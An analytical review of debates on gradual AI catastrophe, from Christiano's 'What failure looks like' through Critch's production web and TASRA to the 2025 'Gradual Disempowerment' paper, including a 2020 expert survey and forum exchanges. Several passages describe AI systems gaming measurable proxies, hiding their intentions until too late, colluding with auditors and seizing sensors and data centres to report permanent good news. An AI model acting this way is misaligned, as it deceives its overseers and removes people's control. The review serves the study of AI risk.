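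Clarke was also unsure how bad the permanent version would be. The possibilities ranged from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people had corrected the proxies along the way but could use only part of the universe's resources. Even a small case is hard to judge, as CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, shows. Citing a podcast, Clarke reported that one year's figures showed an 80 per cent fall in New York's recorded crime, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Crime had apparently still fallen a lot, but Clarke thought it plausible that pressure to improve the numbers had made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been.

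Readers disagreed about whether people would be able to see what had gone wrong. Shah argued that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing workers one at a time shouldn't make institutions much harder to understand. A commenter called Ofer replied that it is easier to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page than to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post. Clarke accepted that the scenario in Part I was closer to replacing individual people than to replacing whole institutions, but doubted that institutions would keep their human structure for long, since a firm run by AI, for example, has no need to start its managers as trainees.

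In a footnote, Clarke worried that Part I could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment, but left the possibility "for another time". More than four years later, Kulveit and colleagues made a closely related claim the centre of their paper.

### First place in the 2019 Review

On 1 February 2021 the moderators announced that the post had come first in the *2019 Review*. The ranking of 116 posts used votes from the 61 of 88 voters who had at least 1,000 karma. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about trained systems that develop goals of their own, came second. The moderator habryka noted that the votes correlated little with the posts' karma, so the ranking didn't just reflect their original popularity. But people voted on the post as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether they preferred Part I or Part II.

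In the comments under the post, one reader admitted that it was light on detail but found its stories "much more compelling as descriptions-of-the-future" than the usual ones, which tended to describe what would happen if people ignored the problem. The same reader singled out Part II as a good abstract description of the kind of outcome they were working to prevent. Another valued the post for showing how familiar risks could play out in a slow takeoff. That reader had not understood Part II at first but came to see it as the "treacherous turn" of Bostrom's older story, spread across many systems instead of happening in one.

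A third reader recommended reading the post alongside research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The reader thought the two raised similar concerns but differed on whether adapting current methods was likely to work.

The most detailed assessment came from a reader who had found the post because other people called it a "newer, better alternative" to stories about a sudden leap in AI. They were more sceptical of Part II than of Part I and shared Ngo's doubts about whether the systems could coordinate. They had cited the post many times, mostly to explain how apps that compete for attention resemble Part I. They also wanted "someone (not me)" to develop the idea further and connect it to existing systems.

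Ngo became less confident in Part II when he reread the post. In October 2021, more than a year after Pace's summary, Clarke couldn't find a very short, clear summary to send people, and so wrote one.

### The 2020 survey

The best evidence of what specialists thought is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was responsible. The five were those most prominent in earlier discussion, and two of them came from Christiano's post, published only 17 months before the survey.

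| Scenario | What respondents had to imagine |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Part II | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically; people die out or permanently lose all influence |
| Part I | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence |
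| War | Developments in AI make a human war worse, and the war causes the catastrophe |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. These probabilities are conditional on AI causing an existential catastrophe. A researcher who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and gave Part I 12 per cent, would therefore put the chance of a Part I catastrophe at 1.2 per cent.

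Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. Each scenario was given 70 per cent or more by at least one respondent, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less each. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5 per cent and a quarter at or above 20 per cent. Respondents also weren't confident in their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

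A breakdown that Clarke helped to publish that September reported mean probabilities of 18 per cent for Part I, 16 per cent for Part II and 16 per cent for "Superintelligence". An equal split among the six options would have given each about 17 per cent, so Part I's two-point lead means very little. One commenter discounted even that lead, arguing that a story resembling ordinary life will always seem more plausible. But respondents gave the two parts of Christiano's post about a third of the total probability between them, roughly twice what they gave "Superintelligence", the older takeover story. And 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, although they may only have come to think something else would happen first.

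Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised caution because they had found problems with the survey's design, particularly in how they separated the scenarios. They said they would do many things differently another time. Their definition of an AI catastrophe technically included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

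The wording of Part I matters more here because respondents had to leave out any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part II also occurred. Christiano expected a robot takeover soon after the events of Part I, so some of what he had in mind would have counted under another heading, and respondents were judging a milder and more self-contained story than his.

In 2021 *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, brought the results to a wider audience. It described Part I as "Goodharting ourselves to death" and compared humanity to a king whose flatterers tell him all is well while his kingdom falls apart. It gave the winner as "Nobody in particular!" and noted that everyone surveyed already worked on AI safety or governance. The results therefore don't show what machine-learning researchers in general thought of the idea.

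### DeepMind's choice of mechanism

In November 2022, members of the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a *Threat Model Literature Review* and a shorter post that sorted the main accounts of AI catastrophe. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) lists eight authors for the shorter post, including Shah.

DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorts each account by its technical cause and by how it leads to catastrophe. The causes include specification gaming, in which training rewards the wrong behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Either can lead to catastrophe through a misaligned system that seeks power, or through complex interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

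The team put Part II under power-seeking, with both technical causes, alongside Carlsmith's report and several others. The literature review's summary of Part II specified that influence included control of nuclear weapons, which cleared up the misunderstanding Shulman had complained about in 2019. Part I isn't among the power-seeking accounts and fits the other route best, as specification gaming by many systems that society relies on. The team wrote of this route that they "haven't analyzed the multiple-systems case very much".

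They then judged that if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the most likely cause would be a system trained with human feedback that develops a goal of its own, seeks power and hides its intentions until it is too late. This is close to Part II's account of how training goes wrong, but without the cascade of failures across society.

A commenter thought they had chosen the wrong story. Training on human feedback already rewards an AI for whatever makes people approve, including deceiving them, so the commenter saw no need to add a hidden plan. If companies used such systems to run most of the economy, and the deceptive ones made more money, the result would be the failure described in Part I. The commenter thought a story with fewer assumptions should get a higher probability.

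One of the DeepMind authors replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which isn't useful. A useful story, the author said, should cover a large share of the probability and suggest something to work on. The author guessed that catastrophe with explicit deception was about 20 times as likely as catastrophe without it. Researchers could also work on deception, because if an AI in some sense knows that it is doing something its designers didn't intend, they can try to extract that knowledge.

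The 20-to-1 ratio was a guess, and the survey respondents had been nowhere near as sure that Part I was less likely. But the second half of the reply helps explain why alignment researchers could take Part I seriously and still work on something else. DeepMind's team had compiled its review to help choose research projects, and a laboratory can study a single deceptive system, whereas studying Part I would take a whole economy. In a later review of the post, one of its authors still endorsed the team's account but was somewhat unsure whether this kind of deception would arise in language models.

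### Courses, and research on Part I

The post became a standard introductory text for people entering the field. The curriculum page for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers, linked to it in October 2021. So did the Existential Risks Introductory Course in August 2022, and the strategy curriculum of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, in March 2024. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours linked to it in its 2022 profile of AI risk, and at least one university group had it on its syllabus.

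Both parts had therefore received plenty of attention by 2024, at least among people concerned with AI safety. Both also had supporters, but Part I's supporters disagreed about what it described and whether that was a separate danger from power-seeking.

The two parts differed more in how people used them. Part II shared its central idea with a growing body of work on deception and learned goals. Much of the credit for that belongs elsewhere, since Christiano had presented Part II as an instance of an older concern, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* treated that concern more fully. Still, anyone who wanted to work on the problem in Part II had a research community to join.

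Clarke's essay and the comparisons that followed it discussed Part I. Clarke suggested building a game-theoretic model of how people get stuck and looking for historical cases in which they escaped. Neither the survey nor DeepMind's review took up these suggestions. Some authors linked to the post from work on related problems, including recommender systems in May 2019, the economics of delegating tasks to agents in February 2020 and biased human ratings in November 2023. The links don't show that any of this work began with Part I, and people were studying recommender systems for other reasons.

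A commenter on the post asked Christiano whether anybody was running numerical simulations of his ideas, or whether they were "just open-loop thoughts". Another reader suggested looking at Ought, a research organisation he worked with, and at his own work at OpenAI. That work was relevant to Part I because it aimed to let people train AI on tasks whose results they can't easily judge, but he had begun it before he wrote the post. It was meant to prevent the problem, and did not settle how a society would lose control in the way he described or how anyone could tell that this had started.

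## What other gradual-failure stories appeared before 2025, and who took them up?

In spring 2021, two LessWrong posts set out in much more detail how a society might lose control to AI that seemed to be working well. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted his on 31 March. Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* a week later. He had written it months before, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. The two men described similar events but disagreed about the cause.

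### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes failures in which power lies with many AI systems or institutions instead of one. Critch's main story begins with software that advises managers. It reads a company's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and soon runs the staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the *production web*, includes builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and factories whose robots can make almost anything, and it no longer needs to buy from anyone outside. Its companies replace nearly all their workers, giving them generous retirement packages. They also switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow,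 which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

At this stage people are doing well. Goods are very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because a case under competition law depends on whether consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The companies no longer have any reason to please people. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

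Critch then tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or decline. The ending stays the same each time. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go elsewhere than by persuading that person alone.

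In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going. If one company slows down, another takes its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, commented as tkgilbert that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, matters more here than what any particular firm does. Critch therefore wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce the pressure and help rivals reach agreements, in addition to aligning individual systems.

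In Part I of his 2019 post, Christiano mainly blames optimising what can be measured, which can go wrong inside a single organisation. Critch's story depends on many organisations, and it needn't be gradual. In his fastest version, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company within five months, and early in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

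Critch credited the blogger Scott Alexander with the idea of the "ascended economy" (2016), a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving their values. He also cited *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), in which Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. A commenter pointed out that Philip K. Dick's short story *Autofac* had described something similar in 1955. Critch's own contribution was mainly the argument that changing who does what would not change the outcome.

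### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Christiano couldn't see why the companies would pursue production for its own sake if their AI was aligned with their shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but its shareholders would receive the proceeds. If oxygen was running short, their AI would work as hard to secure it as other systems worked to build factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

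Critch replied that the board would have stopped holding those meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board regularly. This slows the company down, so the board tells the system to check less often. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. Each system has followed its instructions, but the companies as a group have moved away from what people want.

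Christiano called keeping a board happy while drifting further from what it really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". Part of his dispute with Critch was about what the word meant. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to round "nearly aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison is relevant only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them, and the two disagreed about whether that would happen.

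They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive economy. Christiano thought it cost very little. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income, and one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Even that may be too high. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of

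10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so the owner's share falls by less than a third. Competition of this kind would take an extremely long time to push out people who cared about other people.

Critch accepted that the long-run cost was tiny, but expected damage early on from cooperation between groups that care only about power. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One contains a subculture that cares only about power and makes its host more productive, so the other culture copies the subculture to keep up. The two subcultures now share a simple goal, so they can cooperate more easily than their hosts can.

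Christiano asked for an example and questioned why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate better than America and China. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would select against the generous firm. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but firms that respect their owners' wishes could make the same deal. Critch then said he would try to sort out the main confusions in a new post. Christiano made the stronger case on this point, because Critch never showed why the companies that ignored people would be the ones to cooperate.

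Carl Shulman, who had pressed Christiano about robot armies in 2019, doubted that governments would let the story come true. By his figures, China and the United States with its NATO allies and Japan made up roughly two-fifths of the world economy, and he thought AI and computing were even more concentrated. He argued that these powers were willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for much lesser reasons than preventing human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Shulman thought most of the risk would be removed if AI tried to help its users and didn't lie to them or murder them. Critch put the chance of extinction this century from a race to the bottom between cultures at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most.

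Another commenter described a case in which the AI means well. Two governments let AI systems handle military decisions. The systems sincerely but mistakenly believe that threatening instant retaliation is the best strategy, and they tell the leaders so. Shulman thought it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that were so bad at predicting disaster. The commenter replied that leaders might trust the systems because they did well at other things. This story illustrates better than the production web how a catastrophe could happen despite intent alignment, but it requires the systems to be incompetent in one crucial respect.

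Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment for commercial reasons, so he thought an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries might reach agreements. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story, the companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail. Rohin Shah thought that failures of both alignment and coordination made the stories more plausible, and that fixing either one would make them much less plausible, and Critch agreed.

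### The sensors in Christiano's 2021 story

The 2019 post said that people would keep correcting bad proxies until the corrections became too complicated for them. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes these corrections and the failures that prompt them. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy tampers with communications to make everything look fine.

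People fix each of these problems. They penalise an adviser if its fraud comes to light later, add satellites and cameras, and audit the auditors. When criminals start using drones to rob and kidnap, new rules make every attack traceable to somebody who can be held responsible. Nobody really understands the rules, but the attacks stop. People judge treaties the same way, by the fact that no one is dying. In effect, they have trained their machines to make sure no trouble is ever reported.

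AI watchdogs can explain real dangers at first, but eventually people can't tell these from invented ones. Sceptical automated auditors always find a problem they can't demonstrate in terms people understand, while ordinary ones always find nothing wrong. Stopping the machines would mean accepting military defeat unless rival countries stopped too. Meanwhile, people are healthier, have beautiful new homes and mostly like the results.

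Then the machines take over the sensors. They seize data centres, replace the records with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. Christiano thought people would probably either die as a by-product or survive without power on a negligible share of the machines' resources. The story therefore shows explicitly the violent takeover that many readers had missed in the 2019 post, and it comes after a long period of apparent success. In the comments, he stressed that every machine in the story is misaligned. Critch had roughly a different case in mind, in which machines try to help people but fail because of how the other machines behave.

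Christiano's best guess was that alignment would be easier than in the story, society less competent and the outcome better. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Wei Dai thought something else would probably go wrong first, such as AI-powered propaganda driving people collectively insane. Another commenter asked why one of the inspecting machines wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that people would have to be unable to grasp the plan's dangers even when somebody pointed them out, and he agreed that this made the story more pessimistic than his usual view. This assumption is also the story's weakest point, because the ending requires every warning system to fail.

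### Harm with nobody in charge

Critch returned to the production web two years later with Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. To cover every case, they borrowed their method from fault trees, the branching diagrams safety engineers use to trace how a system could fail. The branches divide risks by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were united, and whether they acted deliberately.

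The first of the six types is "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single institution is mainly responsible for creating the technology that does the harm. The other five types depend on what the creators intended. Creators who want different things may have no common intention, so the first type also covers cases that the other five miss. Critch and Russell's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

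Their first invented story is slower. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether job applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate and arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests leads the algorithm to predict even more. Neither the employers nor the police intend to create this cycle.

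The second story in *TASRA* is the production web, but the companies' goals have changed. In the 2021 version, they could "loosely be described" as maximising production. In *TASRA*, they are a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about where the unwanted goals come from, since executives do sometimes value size and status more than their shareholders would like. He could still reply that software with those same priorities is misaligned with the shareholders. The ending is also less certain. In the best case, people shut the web down and suffer decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

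Critch and Russell discuss mostly regulatory remedies. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent for testing algorithms, and suggest that companies might have to account for their use of computing power as they do for money. But inspecting companies one at a time wouldn't reveal a production web, so they also argue that some institution will eventually have to monitor how systems interact across the world.

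### Many small disruptions and one shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh first posted her account of gradual catastrophe in January 2024. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions interact over time and weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh was arguing against a common definition of existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord, for example, had described as "a single decisive event".

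An invented example shows how the damage can add up. A country can recover from any blackout shorter than 20 days. Fake emergency broadcasts teach people to ignore real ones, which cuts the limit by 6 days. Hackers get into household devices and slow down repairs, which cuts it by 5. A run of financial crises leaves families with less food at home, which cuts it by 4. The country could survive a 10-day blackout with any one of these problems, so an official who assessed them separately would see nothing to worry about. Together they lower the limit to 5 days, and the same blackout is a disaster. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the problems can also make each other worse.

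Her own scenario is set in 2035 and combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Convincing fakes influence elections, constant monitoring makes people censor themselves, and automated trading makes markets more volatile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

Kasirzadeh's story differs from the 2019 post and the production web because AI doesn't have to run the economy or pursue any goal. People can do much of the damage by misusing it. The final shock resembles the one in Part II of the 2019 post, but in that post powerful machines survive the shock and prevent people from recovering, while in Critch's story people depend on factories they can't shut down. Kasirzadeh explains how society could become fragile better than she explains why a collapse would be permanent. It isn't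 obvious why a world in which the power has failed and nobody trusts the government could never rebuild. She acknowledges that researchers still need models of how the feedback loops interact and ways to recognise a threshold before society reaches it.

The idea was also relevant to AI ethics researchers, whom Christiano and Critch had barely addressed. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his fears about AI from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argued that the kinds of problems Gebru studied could accumulate until they became existential, so ethics researchers and people worried about existential risk had more in common than they thought.

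### Which of these did people neglect?

Both 2021 posts received attention on LessWrong. Critch's had 271 points and 64 comments by May 2024, and Christiano's had a similar score of 254. The moderators curated both. In *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, which covers 238 voters and 149 posts, Christiano's story came 18th and Critch's post 20th. Both ranked well below the 2019 post's first place, but in the top seventh of the posts that had received a review. By the end of 2023, about 100 later posts and comments had linked to Critch's, although some of these appear twice because their authors published them on two forums.

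Endorsement of Critch's post was more divided. One reviewer considered it among the most important posts ever written on AI catastrophe and made everyone they mentored study it, but doubted that real economies adopt efficient changes as readily as the companies in his story do. Another reader thought the biggest problems did involve AI systems with goals of their own, and so considered the post "a distraction from them". People outside the forum also read the post, including an AI alignment reading group at Oregon State University.

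It is harder to tell how many people took up the production web because of *TASRA*. The uptake of Kasirzadeh's paper among philosophers is clearer. *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2025, and Longterm Wiki's page about it, *Two types of AI existential risk*, lists 22 citations, an approximate count. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws heavily on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that other philosophers had considered too few ways in which AI could threaten human survival. That is quick uptake for philosophy, and the paper first appeared only a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, too recently to have been forgotten by then.

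Eric Drexler's older work on AI services is a stronger candidate for neglect. The reviewer who admired Critch's post thought Drexler's work already contained the post's main insight, but wrote that it was "completely unreadable and so no one cared". This is one reader's opinion, but if it is right, people ignored the idea until somebody else explained it better.

Critch thought people were neglecting the research. He complained that almost no one did technical work on both existential risk and group processes. He also noticed that Christiano was sceptical of most of the work Critch recommended. Partly for that reason, Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers concerned with existential risk would go on neglecting the problems of many people delegating to many AI systems for at least another three to five years.

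## What did gradual-disempowerment research add, and is it the same argument?

Kulveit and colleagues published their paper nearly four years after Critch predicted continued neglect. One of its six authors, David Krueger, had written about AI and human survival with Critch in 2020. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, then condensed the argument into eleven pages for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. As a position paper, it argues for a view rather than reporting experiments. Its full title states that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment.

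### Why do institutions serve people at all?

Kulveit and colleagues make a claim that isn't in Christiano's post. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because those systems need people to function. People steer institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible kind of influence matters more. A café serves coffee to people who have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work, so the economy can look after people without anyone intending it to. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for over a century.

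AI could remove the need for human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate, and AI may be able to do both. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions would then lose business to firms that don't. The damage could start before AI can do these jobs, because people have less reason to spend years training for a job that may disappear. As people earn less from work, a smaller part of the economy responds to what they buy.

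In the milder version, people stay well off by owning shares or receiving state payments, while almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities, though they may still have plenty of cheap entertainment.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. This limit weakens if AI systems write and recommend content, and increasingly read it too. The paper's example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these posts and articles ended up in the training data of later models. Even models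 from other companies can now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is at most an early hint of how culture could spread without people.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares a state that lives off AI profits to a *rentier state*, which depends less on its citizens because much of its money comes from a source such as oil. In an invented example, a government spends 20 a year on schools and clinics. Without them people would earn a third less, so the government would lose a third of its revenue from wages. That loss is larger than the 20 it spends only if wages bring in more than 60. If AI profits replaced most of that revenue, the government might no longer have a financial reason to fund schools and clinics.

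| | Revenue from wages | Revenue from AI profits | Saved by closing schools and clinics | Wage revenue lost | Net effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 90 | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| After automation | 15 | 285 | 20 | 5 | +15 |

After automation the government is three times as rich and could easily keep every school open, but it would now save money by closing them. The example leaves out elections, which still give politicians a reason to please people. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. They also expect automated policing to make protest less effective.

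The evidence for this premise is suggestive at best. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it still depends on its people's work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed neither. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges a version of this difficulty, saying that the influence it describes is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".

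The last step in the gradual-disempowerment argument is that people's loss of influence in one part of society can spread to others, sometimes through attempts to fix it. An obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. If the state instead tries to protect people from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state would make it more vulnerable to beliefs they had absorbed from an AI-driven culture. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising against limits on it.

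The argument about the links between economy, culture and state is the most distinctive part of the paper, and it needs more support than the paper gives it. The paper describes these links as neutral, so a healthy institution could also help repair a damaged one. Its pessimistic conclusion depends on the further claim that incentives to replace people push all three in the same direction. The paper gives good reasons to expect such incentives, but doesn't estimate how strong they would be compared with opposing forces.

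### How does the argument compare with Part I?

In both Part I and the 2025 paper, rising wealth hides the loss of control, countries that slow down fall behind, and overseeing AI becomes too complicated for people. They differ more in what causes the loss of control.

| | Part I | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Has intent alignment failed? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What does the optimising? | AI systems that pursue measurable proxies | Competing firms, states and cultures that use AI |
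| What locks the loss in? | People can't understand or outwit the systems | People have nothing left that institutions need |
| Does the story end in force? | Not in the text, though Christiano expected a robot takeover soon afterwards | It needn't, though automated police could suppress resistance |

The two arguments do differ over intent alignment, but by less than the table suggests. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". A police system told to reduce reported crime follows its specification perfectly when it hides crimes. Christiano would call that system misaligned, because the police chief wanted less crime. Some of what the 2025 paper presents as failure despite alignment is therefore the same failure Christiano describes in Part I.

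Part I doesn't account for cases in which people lose influence even though the AI works as intended. For example, if a company's owners want to replace their staff and its AI does exactly what the owners want, the staff lose their income and their influence.

The two works also describe different dangers from machine armies. In *What failure looks like*, military leaders give an order and find that the machines ignore it. In the 2025 paper, the public is protected partly because human soldiers can refuse orders. Replacing them with machines that always obey would remove this protection, so even an army with perfect intent alignment is part of the problem.

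The two arguments also differ in what drives the harm. Part I could happen inside one police force that trains its software on the wrong figure. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) relies on competition, as does Critch's production web, and says the drift needs no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". But it also predicts that AI will make existing bad incentives worse by following them more effectively, which is very close to Part I.

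Christiano's explanation of why people can't reverse the change depends on what the machines are trying to do. In Part I, millions of systems end up working against any large attempt at repair, a point he repeated on AXRP (2021). The 2025 argument doesn't require the systems to want anything. People whom nobody employs have no leverage in a strike, and people with little money have hardly more in a boycott. Clarke had suggested in 2020 that people might become trapped because they depended on AI. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add that AI-run institutions would stop depending on people. Both could happen at once, which would leave people much weaker than either would alone.

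Force is less central to the 2025 paper, but it still plays a part. People could die because food and land had become too expensive, without any robot army attacking them. But hungry people usually try to take food, and someone or something would have to stop them. The automated police the paper describes could do this. In both Christiano's later remarks and the 2025 paper, people therefore face machines they can't overpower, though the machines may be following human orders in only one of the two.

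### How does the paper credit Christiano and Critch?

Kulveit and colleagues cite the 2019 post twice. They first cite it in the section on the economy, to support the claim that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. In the survey of related work, they write that Christiano "makes the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely", and then quote the post's short summaries of Part I and Part II.

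A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that the paper misdescribed Christiano's 2019 post, because Part II of the post is itself a scenario of sudden disempowerment. The commenter was right, and the passage quoted in the paper ends with the words "sudden breakdowns". Christiano had argued against the narrower idea that a powerful AI system would take its creators by surprise. The mistake makes the whole post look like a forerunner of the 2025 thesis, when only Part I comes close.

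The paper acknowledges Critch more clearly. It says that one of the risks in *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's taxonomy, "matches ours", and it quotes their description of the production web at length. It also cites Critch and Krueger's 2020 work and a 2024 post in which Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance of human extinction through the gradual surrender of control to AI. It doesn't cite Critch's 2021 post on the production web.

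In its conclusion, "Gradual Disempowerment" describes itself as generalising earlier work on how AI might affect the economy and culture in isolation. The conclusion cites a 2018 economics paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz and a 2023 paper on "machine culture", but not Christiano. The paper's survey of related work goes back further, to a 2002 article in which Bostrom described evolutionary competition slowly eroding human values and called this ending a whimper.

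Kulveit knew Christiano's post, having commented on it in 2019. The links under *What failure looks like* include the June 2022 announcement of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, to which Kulveit belongs. The post may therefore have influenced the paper more than two citations suggest. But in its citations, the paper treats Part I as related work and the production web as a match.

### Would people with aligned advisers lose control?

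The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the main objection in the comments under the paper's announcement. He doubted the scenario was plausible if developers could, at little extra cost, make AI systems that do what their users intend. He expected people to ask such systems for advice. If the systems were wise as well as aligned, they would warn a board or government that its plans would leave everyone powerless, and it would choose different plans.

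Greenblatt didn't think this required much cooperation, because selfishness would be enough. Shareholders and ministers don't want to lose control of their companies and ministries. They would insist that the AI systems running these organisations be honest with them, and vote for changes when things went badly. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, everyone else could use the courts against them. He also thought people would be cheap to keep alive, since feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of the world's GDP today and would cost a smaller share of a much larger economy.

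Greenblatt admitted that he hadn't read the paper in detail, and he downvoted his own comment after someone complained about how well readers had received it. His objection, the best-known argument against the 2025 thesis, still deserves attention, partly because Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, had already made it. Greenblatt noted that Christiano used it against an earlier version of the thesis in his 2021 exchange with Critch. Greenblatt also thought that the difference between the paper's story and Part I was important in a world where alignment had failed.

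One of the paper's authors agreed that solving alignment might be enough, but worried that competition would remain hard to avoid because it happens at so many levels. If cooperation required large sacrifices, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". The author imagined a government that installs a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so its instructions are muddled. Factions then fight over the wording until the system serves the growth of one power structure and everybody else loses influence. Greenblatt accepted that an AI aligned to such a bad target could cause an existential catastrophe. But this makes the target a large part of the problem, and a critic could reasonably call that a failure of alignment too.

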